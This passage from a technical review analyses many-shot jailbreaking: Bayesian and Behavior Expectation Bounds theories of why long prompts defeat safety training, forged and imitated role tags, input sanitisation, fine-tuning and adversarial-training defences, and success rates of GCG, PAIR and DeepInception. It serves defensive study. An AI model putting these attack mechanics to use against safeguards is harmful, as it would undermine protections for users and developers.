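### Where models depart from the simple law

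In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the premise that in-context learning is Bayesian. Suppose a model has read the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and has to predict the next one. If it is a Bayesian learner, first inventing more patients from its own predictions should not change its forecast on average, because the invented patients contain no new information. In experiments on simple synthetic data, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke this rule in certain settings. Their predictions could hold steady over a short run of invented data and drift over a longer one.

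The law also ignores the order of the examples, which is a more practical problem. Multiplying the same ratios in a different order gives the same odds, so the law predicts that a safety demonstration will have the same effect anywhere in the prompt. But as noted above, Chen and colleagues' safety demonstration worked far better at the end of the prompt than at the start. The law may still describe averages over many shuffled prompts, but it cannot help a defender decide where to put a safety demonstration.

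Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, keep the Bayesian framework but let each example count for less than the one before. If the nth example adds evidence in proportion to n^(−d), with d between 0 and 1, the total grows roughly as n^(1−d), and

log odds = b + g·n^(1−d)

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds and g is the strength of the evidence. The harmful task overtakes the safe one when the log odds reach zero, at n = (−b/g)^(1/(1−d)). If d is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the size of b quadruples the number of examples needed. Going from prior odds of 1 to 1,000 to odds of 1 to 1,000,000 doubles b, so a model that used to switch to the harmful task after 10 examples now switches after 40, compared with 20 under the simple law. Suppressing the prior therefore delays the attack more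 than Arora and colleagues' formula suggests, but it still doesn't prevent it.

Bigelow and colleagues tested their model on yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism, with up to 128 examples. They also used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a language model's internal state to push it towards or away from a behaviour. In their formula, steering adds a constant to the log odds, which amounts to changing the prior. For steering strengths not used in fitting, the predicted probabilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.97 or 0.98 on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The correlations for the predicted crossover points were 0.91 to 0.97.

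The fits are impressive, but the researchers estimated four parameters separately for each model and dataset, and choosing between "yes" and "no" is much simpler than writing a harmful answer several paragraphs long. The pattern also no longer held under very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards 50–50. The formula fitted Llama 3.1 70B as well, though that model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

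### The Behavior Expectation Bounds theorem

Wolf and colleagues asked whether a prompt that defeats safety training must exist. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 to +1 for a behaviour such as politeness. A model's behaviour after a prompt is defined as the expected score of the next sentence it writes.

The theorem begins by writing the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture of two components:

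P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and w is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. (The paper calls this weight α, but α is used above for the slope of the power law.) The theorem requires w to be greater than zero, however small. It also requires P₋ to be bad after every possible prompt, meaning that its expected score never rises above some negative number γ.

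The remaining premise is that the components are distinguishable. In text sampled from P₋, the log-probability of each new sentence must on average be more than β higher under P₋ than under P₊. This average difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Given these premises, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the expected score below γ + ε, and it needs no more than

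(1/β)·(ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences.

The proof has three steps. The margins add up, so some text s of m sentences is at least e^(βm) times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. Conditioning the mixture on s then changes the odds of the two components from w/(1 − w) to

(w/(1 − w)) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Finally, scores lie between −1 and +1, so the whole model's expected score differs from P₋'s by at most 2 divided by these odds. A long enough prompt makes this difference smaller than ε.

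When w is one in a million, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, nine sentences are enough. Lowering w to one in a billion raises the number to 13. The arithmetic is almost the same as in the Bayesian law, with w in place of the prior and β in place of K·ln(P_h/P_s).

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common defences, adding further assumptions for the first two:

- If the developer puts a fixed safety prompt before the user's text, the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to its length.
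- In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker has to outweigh them. Many-shot jailbreaking avoids this cost because the attacker writes both sides of the dialogue.
- If the system generates N answers and returns the best, the limit rises by ln(N)/β. With β = 2, choosing from a thousand answers costs the attacker three or four sentences.

*Mission Impossible* (2024) proves a similar result under different assumptions, showing that an attacker can still jailbreak a model after preference training. Both results are existence proofs, and neither shows that real models meet its assumptions.

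### Testing the premises

Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat on statements that showed an undesired behaviour and used it as a substitute. They fed prompts written by this copy to the original chat model one sentence at a time. For disagreeable behaviour, their estimates of w and β implied that the original model would start showing the behaviour after about three sentences, close to what they observed. A safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Across the behaviours they studied, they estimated that ln(1/w) was between 18 and 30, which means an initial weight between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion.

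These figures are rough because a fine-tuned copy is not a true component of the original. Another part of the study shows that bad sentences alone do not always change the model's behaviour. To estimate β, the researchers needed a chat model that resisted, so they used text in which line breaks separated the bad sentences, and the model continued to behave well. The prompts that did change its behaviour contained Llama 2's role tags. Both formats supply bad sentences in the theorem's terms, but the outcome depended on the format.

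The mixture premise is demanding because it requires one component to stay bad after every prompt. Sorting the sources of a model's training text into two groups does not guarantee this. For example, a model might ignore its prompt and write a bad sentence one time in a thousand. The probability that it writes n bad sentences in a row is 0.001ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no persistently bad component has a positive weight. No prompt can misalign this model, although it misbehaves with a nonzero probability. The paper's abstract states the result for any behaviour with a finite probability, which is broader than the theorem.

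A useful language model responds to its prompt, but it can quote or analyse bad text and then return to its normal conduct, as it must when the forum moderators give it fifty hateful messages. A component that can recover in this way does not satisfy the premise. To support describing the model as a mixture, Wolf and colleagues report that a simple classifier could separate good from bad statements using the internal state of LLaMA models, with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviours. This is good evidence that the models represent the difference, but much weaker evidence that they contain a persistent bad speaker.

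Distinguishability need not be constant for the argument to hold. Wolf and colleagues show that the margin can shrink as β/n^η, with η between 0 and 1, because the total evidence still grows without limit, roughly as n^(1−η). Bigelow and colleagues fitted the same form to real models. But if the margin shrinks fast enough, the total is finite. With a margin of β/n², for example, the total never exceeds about 1.64β. If that is less than ln(1/w), the bad component cannot be expected to overtake the good one at any prompt length.

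Safety training may even help the attacker in this respect. The estimated β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues suggest that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive, so each bad sentence becomes stronger evidence. They leave this as a conjecture, and testing two behaviours in one pair of models is not enough to settle it.

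The remaining requirement is that w be greater than zero. Language models normally give every token some probability, which makes any bad sentence possible but does not guarantee a bad component with a positive weight, as the example of the model that ignores its prompt shows. A developer could not easily prove that the weight is zero, because a test of several thousand ordinary prompts would almost certainly miss a weight of one in 66 million.

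### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not predict failure if the context window is shorter than the shortest effective prompt, so Wolf and colleagues mention length limits as a possible guardrail. Such a limit would be hard to rely on while β is large. At β = 5, the length at which an effective prompt is guaranteed to exist stays above 100 sentences only if w is below about 10^(−217). Shorter prompts may also work, because their formula gives only an upper limit on the length needed. A length limit is more promising if the defender can also reduce β.

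The theorem also does not cover complete removal of a behaviour, because w would then be zero. Its guarantee concerns only the next sentence, so it does not cover many answers that start badly and end well. In the experiments, the researchers classified each answer by its first sentence, so a model that begins to comply and then refuses would count as misaligned, though it might give the attacker nothing useful.

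Checks outside the model can also protect users without contradicting the proof. The result on choosing the best of N answers assumes that the system must return one of them even if all are bad, so it does not rule out a classifier that blocks the prompt or withholds every answer. The attacker may be able to deceive the classifier, but that is a separate question from what the model would have written.

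The theorem also applies to a model whose weights and internal workings stay fixed while it answers, so Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that control the model's internal state during use. The findings of Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the simplest of these, steering away from harm by a fixed amount, may not be enough. If such steering only subtracts a constant from the log odds, a longer prompt can make up the difference, just as it can with a lower prior. The steering would have to grow stronger with the number of demonstrations or reduce the effect of each one.

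### What a defence has to change

Ordinary safety training mainly makes harmful behaviour less probable at the outset, which in both accounts gives the least protection for the effort. A defence can achieve more by reducing the evidence each demonstration provides, preferably so that the total evidence stays finite however long the prompt becomes. It can also lower P_h, so that the model still refuses after recognising the harmful pattern.

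The total can be finite even for a Bayesian learner. Suppose the model allows for a third task, in which the prompt shows an assistant complying with harmful requests but the real assistant then refuses. Suppose also that this task has a prior probability of one in ten thousand, while the complying assistant has one in a million. Both tasks predict the demonstrations equally well, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of refusal however many demonstrations are added, and the probability of the complying task never rises above about 1%.

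A model has to learn that third task in training, but Anthropic's supervised training, which included harmful demonstrations followed by harmless replies, did not flatten the slope. In theory, a model could read a forged dialogue without imitating it, but the mathematics does not show which training would produce such a model, or whether it would still learn from users' harmless examples.

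## Fine-tuning a model to resist many-shot prompts

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to train a model to read a forged dialogue without continuing it. Panickssery had also worked on Anthropic's 2024 study, in which extra training raised the intercept of the curve but left its slope largely unchanged. The two researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 4,000 examples. They tested this training alone and with input sanitisation, which strips forged role tags from a user's text.

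The training almost eliminated jailbreaks in prompts with up to 48 demonstrations, and it removed the downward slope on three of four datasets. The researchers also estimated how long a prompt would have to be for the protection to fail. But they compared that length with the wrong context window, which makes the estimate look more reassuring than it is.

### Input sanitisation and imitated tags

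A chat model reads role tags as special tokens. If the application doesn't filter what users type, an attacker can put those tokens inside a message to make part of it look like earlier assistant turns. Input sanitisation deletes the tokens before the model reads the message. Users lose almost nothing, because they rarely have a reason to type such tokens, and the developer doesn't have to change the model.

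The attacker can respond by writing the same dialogue with other labels. The relabelling tests on Claude 2.0 showed that a model can work out from repetition that unfamiliar labels mark two speakers. Ackerman and Panickssery simulated this response by replacing the real tags with random labels. The fake dialogue stays in the prompt, so their results for sanitisation show how well the model resists imitated tags.

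Sanitisation also requires control of the application. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the filter, so the researchers wanted training that would be enough by itself. They acknowledge that people who have the weights can also undo safety training.

### What the training set contains

The attack examples in the training set contained many fake exchanges, followed by a final request and a correct reply, such as a refusal. The training loss counted only that reply, so the model was not trained to produce the harmful answers before it. In the Bayesian account, such training could let a model resist a prompt of any length.

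When an attacker uses the real tags, a forged assistant turn has the same format as one the model wrote, so the model has to learn that earlier misconduct is no reason for more. Other attack prompts in the training set used imitated tags. Without them, the model might have learned to resist only attacks that use the real tags, and sanitisation would then have pushed attackers towards imitated tags, which the model had not learned to resist.

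The researchers included the ordinary conversations because a model trained only on attack prompts could learn to refuse at the end of any long dialogue, or to depart from whatever the assistant had been doing. In some of these long chats an assistant answers harmless questions, and in others it refuses one harmful request after another. In both cases the right final reply is consistent with the earlier ones.

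The number-sequence tasks preserve the model's in-context learning. The model can complete a sequence correctly only by following the examples before it, so it cannot do well on the whole training set by ignoring examples.

### Slopes and final likelihoods

The researchers measured the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token of the harmful reply and took its logarithm. A value of 0 corresponds to an NLL of 1, and higher values are safer. The slope is the change in this logarithm each time the number of demonstrations doubles, so a negative slope means longer prompts make the harmful reply more probable.

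The datasets Harmful1 to Harmful3 consist of harmful requests, and the fourth demonstrates insulting the user. Each table cell gives the value for the longest prompts, followed by the slope.

| Dataset | Sanitised only | Fine-tuned only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | −0.06; −0.022 | 0.03; −0.011 | 0.03; −0.013 |
| Harmful2 | 0.16; −0.003 | 0.21; +0.010 | 0.22; +0.003 |
| Harmful3 | 0.15; −0.007 | 0.16; +0.002 | 0.18; +0.001 |
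| Insults | 0.29; −0.013 | 0.36; +0.001 | 0.39; +0.005 |

With neither defence, the final value was lower on every dataset, and on Harmful1 it was −0.11. The undefended slope was also steeper than the sanitised slope on all three sets of harmful requests, but on Insults both were −0.013.

That exception matters because insults are the only kind of data that both studies used for the relabelling test, and Anil and colleagues also found that the slope hardly changed. Their results differ on the intercept, since new labels made the attack slightly more effective on Claude 2.0 and less effective on Llama.

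Fine-tuning had a larger effect. On three datasets the slope became zero or slightly positive, so extra demonstrations no longer helped the attacker. The slope stayed negative on Harmful1, and adding sanitisation did not improve it. Combining the two methods gave the highest final values on the other three datasets, but the gains over fine-tuning alone were small.

### Judged answers to the longest prompts

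Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 then judged whether the models' answers to 48-shot attacks were appropriate. The table gives the percentage that passed, with a range where the two judges differed.

| Dataset | Untuned, real tags | Untuned, imitated tags | Fine-tuned, real tags | Fine-tuned, imitated tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
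| Harmful3 | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Sanitisation alone was enough for harmful requests at this length. On insults, the model still abused the user in more than half of its answers by either judge's count. Fine-tuning fixed both problems, and sanitisation made little further difference after that.

With only four demonstrations, the attacks on harmful requests rarely worked even on the untuned model. Insults were again the exception. The untuned model answered appropriately 58% of the time, compared with 98% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the untuned one on Harmful3 (92–93% against 97%), but the difference could be due to chance.

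The published confidence intervals imply about 100 answers per condition. A model could get a perfect score on 100 answers and still have a true failure rate of about 3%, and an attacker can try more than once. The tests also covered only plain many-shot prompts, with real or imitated tags. Combining the attack with another jailbreak made it stronger against Claude 2.0, so these pass rates may not hold against an attacker who combines methods.

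### Effects on normal use

On the OR-Bench questions, fine-tuning significantly reduced over-refusal. The rate of appropriate refusals rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. This is encouraging, because training on thousands of examples that end in refusals could easily have made the model refuse more harmless requests.

The fine-tuned model also did as well as the untuned one on the parity task, the "odd" and "even" test of in-context learning. But the parity task uses digits, and the training set included similar number-sequence tasks, so this result is weaker evidence that the model can still learn from other kinds of demonstration.

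MT-Bench tests conversation with open-ended questions and follow-ups, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. The untuned model averaged 7.85 and the fine-tuned one 7.73, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the follow-up questions alone, the scores were 7.45 and 7.12. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from a gain of 0.28 points to a loss of 0.94, so the results do not rule out a noticeable decline in longer exchanges.

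The judges found no significant difference between the two models when they rated single answers at the end of long harmless conversations, but they preferred the untuned model's answers when they saw both models' answers side by side. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with language models and compare them, Claude preferred the untuned answer 53% of the time and the fine-tuned one 22%. For GPT-4, the figures were 53% and 18%.

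The preference went the other way for refusals. On one set of harmful requests that followed a long run of earlier refusals, Claude chose the fine-tuned model's answer 67% of the time and the untuned model's 15%. Ackerman and Panickssery read the answers and concluded that the untuned model gave short, generic refusals, while the fine-tuned one responded to the particular request. In ordinary conversation, the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that training on a larger and more varied set of normal conversations would prevent this, which is plausible because a developer would normally mix such examples into a much bigger training run.

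### Steering the model's perception of roles

Before settling on fine-tuning alone, the researchers tried using activation steering to tell the model who had written each part of the prompt. Their vectors represented authorship, unlike the persona vectors that Bigelow and colleagues used. One vector came from the pair's earlier research on whether a model recognises its own writing. They derived the others by comparing the model's internal responses to user and assistant tags, or to the text inside those tags.

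They varied the layers and the strength of the vectors, but every version was either too weak to affect the jailbreak or also disrupted the model's normal use of its prompt.

The model may have treated the unfamiliar vectors as noise, so the researchers added vectors during fine-tuning to let it learn what they meant. Some were arbitrary directions, chosen to avoid the main patterns in the model's ordinary activity, and others were learned during training. None reliably did better than fine-tuning without vectors.

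In a further attempt, they first trained the model on tasks that it could solve only by reading the vectors. In one task, it was given random tokens, half marked as the user's and half as the assistant's, and had to repeat the assistant's tokens. The model learned to do this perfectly and could manage close variants, such as giving only the first of the assistant's tokens. It did poorly when asked whether the user or the assistant had written a text, and the skill did not help at all against many-shot jailbreaks.

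These failures do not rule out the view of Ye and colleagues that forged turns influence a model because it treats them as having a role they do not have. If that were the whole explanation, a reliable signal of authorship should have helped, but the model may never have learned to apply the signal outside the practice tasks.

Another method did flatten the slopes. The researchers counted the fake assistant's replies in the training loss along with the real reply, hoping that the model would learn to distinguish the two speakers more sharply. Results on the other tests also looked good. But the researchers abandoned the method as too dangerous, because it trained the model to predict harmful answers and might have taught it to give them.

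### Why the slope changed this time

Both studies trained a model on many-shot attacks that ended in harmless replies, but only the second flattened the slope. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to their use of attack prompts with imitated tags in training. They say that a model fine-tuned without these prompts did not generalise beyond its training set.

Variety of this kind could well make a model less dependent on superficial features of an attack, but a lack of it doesn't obviously explain the earlier failure. In that experiment, Anil and colleagues did not require their model to handle new tags, yet the slope for harmful demonstrations stayed the same.

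The number-sequence tasks may also have contributed. In the 2024 training set, the correct reply was harmless whatever the demonstrations showed, so a model could do well by making harmless replies its default. The newer set included both tasks in which the model had to follow the examples and attacks in which it must not, so no single default would work and the model had to learn when to follow a pattern. This explanation is a conjecture, which researchers could test by training copies of one model with and without the number sequences, and with and without the imitated tags.

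Model size is another possible explanation. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from demonstrations on some tasks, so a flat slope may be harder to achieve in them. Ackerman and Panickssery also use size to explain why sanitisation worked better in their study. They suspect that Llama 3.1 8B was sometimes too weak to recognise the random labels as speakers, and they expect sanitisation to fall further behind fine-tuning in larger models. The near-perfect results for sanitised harmful requests may therefore be due more to Llama's limitations than to the defence.

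The comparison is also limited to relatively short prompts. Anil and colleagues stopped at 30 demonstrations in their supervised experiment and the newer judged tests stopped at 48, so neither study shows how a specially trained model behaves at several hundred. Ackerman and Panickssery accept that the slope might turn downwards in longer prompts. They note that the earlier study found no such change in larger models as demonstrations rose into the hundreds, but those models had not gone through the new training.

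### The projected point of failure

Harmful1 is the only dataset on which the fine-tuned model's NLL still clearly fell as demonstrations were added, so a long enough prompt should jailbreak the model on that dataset. Ackerman and Panickssery took an NLL of around 1.0 as the point where jailbreaks begin and projected that the fine-tuned model would reach it at about 256 demonstrations. Such a prompt would take about 32,000 tokens, roughly four times the model's context window of 8,192 tokens.

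The context window is much longer than that. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) and Meta's model card both list a context length of 128K, or about 128,000 tokens, for the 8B model. The researchers may have confused the model with its predecessor. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, separately from Llama 3.1 8B, released that July, and Chen and colleagues give a limit of 8K for the older model.

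The 48-shot prompts, at roughly 6,000 tokens, used only about 5% of the actual context window. An attacker could fit around 1,000 demonstrations of the same length, so the projected failure would occur about a quarter of the way into the window.

The projection itself is also uncertain. For the fine-tuned model on Harmful1, the published intercept and slope give

log NLL = 0.10 − 0.011·log₂ n

This reaches 0, the logarithm of 1.0, after about nine doublings, or 545 demonstrations. At 125 tokens each, that is about 68,000 tokens. Starting from the final value of 0.03 at 48 demonstrations instead gives about 320 demonstrations, or 40,000 tokens. With sanitisation as well, the slope is slightly steeper, which lowers the estimate to between 200 and 240 demonstrations. All these estimates fit within the real context window.

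The threshold is a bigger source of doubt. With sanitisation alone, the untuned model's final value on Harmful1 was −0.06, already below the supposed threshold, yet 99% of its answers were appropriate. If failures began only at −0.06, the same equation would put them at more than 20,000 demonstrations, far beyond the context window. The line is almost flat, so a small change in the threshold greatly changes the number of demonstrations needed to reach it.

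At 1,000 demonstrations, the equation predicts a value of about −0.01, just past the researchers' threshold but well above the −0.11 at which nearly half of the untuned model's answers were inappropriate. If the trend stays linear, the fine-tuned model might therefore fail only occasionally even with a full context window. The correction means that an attacker may be able to make the model fail, but it doesn't show that the defence collapses at 32,000 tokens.

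The longer window also lets researchers test the projection on the same model, with prompts of 256, 512 and 1,000 demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might be enough to correct the slope if it did steepen at those lengths.

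## Adversarial training on small transformers and on long prompts

Training a model on attacks with hundreds of demonstrations takes much more computation than training it on short ones, so developers would like to know how well training on short attacks protects against longer ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a tiny transformer that solves regression problems, the training attacks need to grow only with the square root of the length of the attacks the model will face. They also tested real language models, but with optimised strings instead of demonstrations.

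### Why researchers study linear regression

Researchers who study in-context linear regression make up each task and know the correct answer, so they can calculate exactly how far an attack moves the model's prediction. This avoids relying on judges, who can disagree about whether a language model's answer is harmful.

For each prompt, the researchers choose a list of d weights, w, at random. Each demonstration pairs an input x, a list of d random numbers, with the label y = w·x, calculated by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The prompt contains N such pairs and a final input, the query x_q. The model never sees w, so it has to infer the weights from the demonstrations to give the right answer, w·x_q.

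Most of the theory concerns a simplified transformer with a single layer of linear self-attention. Ordinary attention compares the items in a prompt and rescales the results with a function called softmax, and linear attention leaves the rescaling out. If the columns of a matrix E hold the pairs, with a 0 in place of the missing answer, the layer computes

f(E) = E + W_V·E·(Eᵀ·W_KQ·E)/N

W_V and W_KQ are the matrices that training adjusts, and the model's answer appears where the 0 was. With a standard choice of starting values, the trained model's answer simplifies to

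ŷ = (1/N)·(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_N x_N)ᵀ·W·x_q

where W is a single matrix. This amounts to one step of gradient descent: the model starts from a guess of zero for every weight, moves the guess towards values that fit the demonstrations, and applies it to the query. Each demonstration adds one term to the sum, and nothing limits the size of a term.

### Forcing a chosen answer

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved that an attacker can make this model give any answer by corrupting a single demonstration. Suppose that d = 1, W = 1 and the hidden weight is 2, and that the four demonstrations are (1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Each contributes 2 to the sum, so for a query of 1 the model correctly answers 8/4 = 2. An attacker who wants the answer 100 changes the first label to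 a number y′ that satisfies

(y′ + 6)/4 = 100

which gives y′ = 394. The general proof uses the same algebra. The attacker can pick an ordinary-looking input and solve for the label, or pick any label except zero and solve for the input. The result holds at every stage of ordinary training, so more of it would not help.

A label of 394 is easy to spot among 2s and −2s, but the model cannot discard outliers. Anwar and colleagues point out that ordinary least squares, the classical method of linear regression, has a similar weakness. The model is vulnerable because it has learned a method that works well on clean data but was not designed to handle manipulated data.

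The researchers also attacked eight-layer transformers built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They had trained these transformers on regression prompts with 40 demonstrations and d = 20. No simple formula describes what these models compute, so the researchers used gradients to search for effective changes to the prompts. Changing the input of one demonstration was enough to bring the model's answer close to the attacker's target. An attacker who could change only labels generally had to change several.

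### How far adversarial training helped

To make the GPT-2-style models more robust, Anwar and colleagues repeatedly attacked them during training and taught them to answer correctly anyway. Some models had 500,000 steps of this adversarial training from the start, while others had 500,000 ordinary steps followed by 100,000 adversarial ones. The two groups were about equally robust, which suggests that a developer could add this protection to a model that has already been trained.

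Models trained with three corrupted demonstrations per prompt also resisted attacks that corrupted seven, especially when the attacks changed the inputs. But seven is less than a fifth of the 40 demonstrations, whereas in many-shot jailbreaking the attacker writes every demonstration.

Protection carried over less well between different kinds of attack. Training on corrupted labels gave only modest protection against corrupted inputs, and vice versa. Training on corrupted labels also made the models moderately less accurate on clean prompts, while training on corrupted inputs caused little loss of accuracy.

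The attack was less effective on longer prompts when the number of corrupted demonstrations was fixed, because they made up a smaller share of the prompt. When the attacker could corrupt a fixed share of the prompt, prompt length made almost no difference.

Anwar and colleagues then tested whether an attack on one model would make another model give the same answer. Attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers, even when the models started training from different random values. They transferred poorly between larger models, including those with the same architecture and training procedure. The researchers suggest that these larger models may have learned different ways of solving the same task.

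Attacks calculated from the linear model's formula made the GPT-2-style models less accurate but did not make them give the chosen answer. Attacks also transferred poorly between these models and ordinary least squares, particularly when they were built against a transformer. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that GPT-2-style models do not simply carry out either classical method. A proof about the linear model may therefore not apply to a larger transformer, even on the same regression task.

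### Correct examples that mislead

In context hijacking, an attacker uses true statements to lead a model to a wrong answer. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked three versions of GPT-2 to name Rafael Nadal's best sport. All three answered "tennis" until the researchers put repeated statements that Nadal is bad at basketball before the question. The 12-layer version switched to "basketball" after 2 repetitions, the 24-layer version after 8 and the 36-layer version after 11.

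Their theory replaces regression with classification, so the label is the sign of w·x, either +1 or −1. The hidden weights w vary around an average that the model can memorise in training, which gives it a reasonable answer before it sees any demonstrations. The attacker repeats a correctly labelled demonstration whose input closely resembles the query but falls just across the boundary between the two classes. The repeated demonstrations therefore favour the opposite label to the one the memorised average gives.

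Li and colleagues proved that a linear transformer with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent, and that the best step size shrinks as L grows. Their upper limit on the error rate is

error ≤ c₁ − c₂·(1 − a/L)^L

Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, a equals h·d/n, where h is the number of misleading examples and n is the number of demonstrations in each training prompt. More misleading examples raise the limit, while longer training prompts and extra layers lower it.

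The benefit of depth levels off quickly in this formula. If a is 0.5, the term (1 − a/L)^L equals 0.50 with one layer, 0.56 with two and 0.60 with eight, and it never exceeds 0.61. In the researchers' experiments with linear transformers, deeper models kept their accuracy for longer, but enough misleading examples reduced accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing.

Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers. This is compatible with Li's result because the attacks differ. Anwar's attacker searches for the changes that do the most damage to a particular model, whereas Li's repeats a fixed example regardless of the model's depth. The GPT-2 comparison is also weak evidence about depth alone, because the deeper versions are wider and have more parameters. In many-shot jailbreaking, the larger Claude 2.0 models took fewer demonstrations to jailbreak on the insult test, so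 defenders can't count on size for protection.

### Where the square root comes from

Fu and colleagues returned to regression but restricted the attacker. Anwar's attacker can write arbitrarily large numbers, while an attacker on a language model has to choose from a finite vocabulary. In Fu's setting, M more demonstrations follow N clean ones, and the attacker can move the input of each added demonstration by at most ε but can't change its label. M_train is the number of corrupted demonstrations during training, and M_test is the number in an attack on the trained model.

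The worst possible attack is hard to calculate exactly, so the researchers trained the linear model to minimise an upper limit on the error it causes. In the simplest case, where the numbers in each input are independent and have a variance of 1, the trained matrix W just multiplies by one number:

W = 1 / [1 + (d + 1)/(N + M_train) + ε²·d·M_train²/(N + M_train)²]

The last term comes from adversarial training. When it is much larger than the others and M_train is small compared with N, W shrinks roughly as 1/M_train². An attack can change the answer by an amount roughly proportional to M_test·W, and therefore to M_test/M_train². The error measure squares this change, which leads to the general result

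error ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N²·M_test²/M_train⁴)

where O(…) hides constant factors. The result assumes that M_train and M_test are at most of the same order as N, and that ε is of the order of √d, about the typical length of an input.

The fraction in the last term is the fourth power of √M_test / M_train. If that ratio stays the same, so does the attack's contribution to the limit. Doubling the training length therefore allows attacks four times as long.

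| Training length | Test length | √M_test / M_train |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 120 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 400 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 400 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 1.00 |

The formula for W also shows that this robustness makes the model less accurate on clean prompts. With d = 20, N = 40, M_train = 10 and ε = √20, W is about 0.06, compared with 0.70 if ε is zero, so the model's average answer on a clean prompt would be about 6% of the correct value. The model resists corrupted demonstrations by barely using any demonstrations, which is the loss of in-context learning that a defence is supposed to avoid. A single linear layer has few alternatives, because it cannot pick out the suspicious examples.

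The upper limit is also too loose to show that the training is worthwhile. In the simple case, a model that ignores the prompt and always answers zero has an average error of d/2, or 10 when d is 20, and no attack can increase that error. The limit that Fu and colleagues proved for their trained model never drops below 2d, or 40. The square-root rule describes how this limit changes with the lengths of the attacks, and the actual error may change differently.

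### Tests on five language models

Fu and colleagues tested the rule on Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. During training they used GCG, a search program that finds an optimised string to add to the end of a harmful request. They trained separate copies of each model to refuse harmful requests ending in strings of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens. Seven-eighths of each training batch consisted of ordinary instructions and answers, to preserve the model's usefulness.

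They then attacked each copy with strings of 5 to 120 tokens generated by GCG and four other programs, using 100 harmful requests. Each copy answered every attack prompt ten times, and an attack counted as successful if any answer was harmful. Training on strings of 20 tokens reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, for attack strings of up to 120 tokens.

For GCG, the correlation between the success rate and √M_test / M_train was above 0.7 on all five models. The correlations were less consistent for the other programs. For two of them, training had pushed most success rates close to zero, which left little variation to explain. For another, GCQ, the correlation was about 0.7 on several models but zero on Llama 3 8B.

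A positive correlation supports the general direction of the theory more than the specific square-root relationship. Success would also correlate with this ratio if it depended on M_test / M_train, or mostly on the training length. The results for models trained at 20 tokens suggest that the training length matters more than the test length. GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B stayed between 6% and 11% at all test lengths. On Llama 3 8B, it was 5% with 5-token strings and 1% with 120-token strings. Longer attacks had no clear advantage over that range, so the results cannot show where the protection would start to fail.

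Adversarial training had mixed results against other kinds of attack, and training on longer strings did not always help. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the harmful request until it works. Training Vicuna-7B on 20-token strings reduced PAIR's success rate from 84% to 42%, but training on 50-token strings reduced it only to 55%. The 20-token training also reduced the success rate of DeepInception, a role-play attack, from 76% to 0% on the same model.

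Adversarial training took about 12 to 14 hours with 20-token strings and 18 to 20 hours with 50-token strings. It made the models less useful, though their answers to ordinary requests remained roughly comparable to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

### Cheaper training and its cost

Much of that time goes into searching for adversarial strings. Continuous adversarial training avoids the search by altering embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its tokens. Adjusting these numbers with gradients is much faster than trying out different tokens. But users cannot type an altered embedding, so it was unclear why this training protects against text attacks.

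Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, added an embedding step to the linear regression model. They proved an upper bound on the error from corrupted inputs. For a fixed embedding matrix, the bound falls as the perturbations applied to the embeddings during training grow. But the trained matrix can also change with the size of the perturbations, so larger perturbations do not guarantee a lower bound.

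The same formula suggested that the matrix should not stretch some directions much more than others. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty for uneven stretching and tested the training with and without it on six language models. For four of these models, the table gives GCG's success rate and the model's win rate against Davinci003 on ordinary requests. Each cell lists results for the original model, continuous training, and continuous training with the penalty, in that order.

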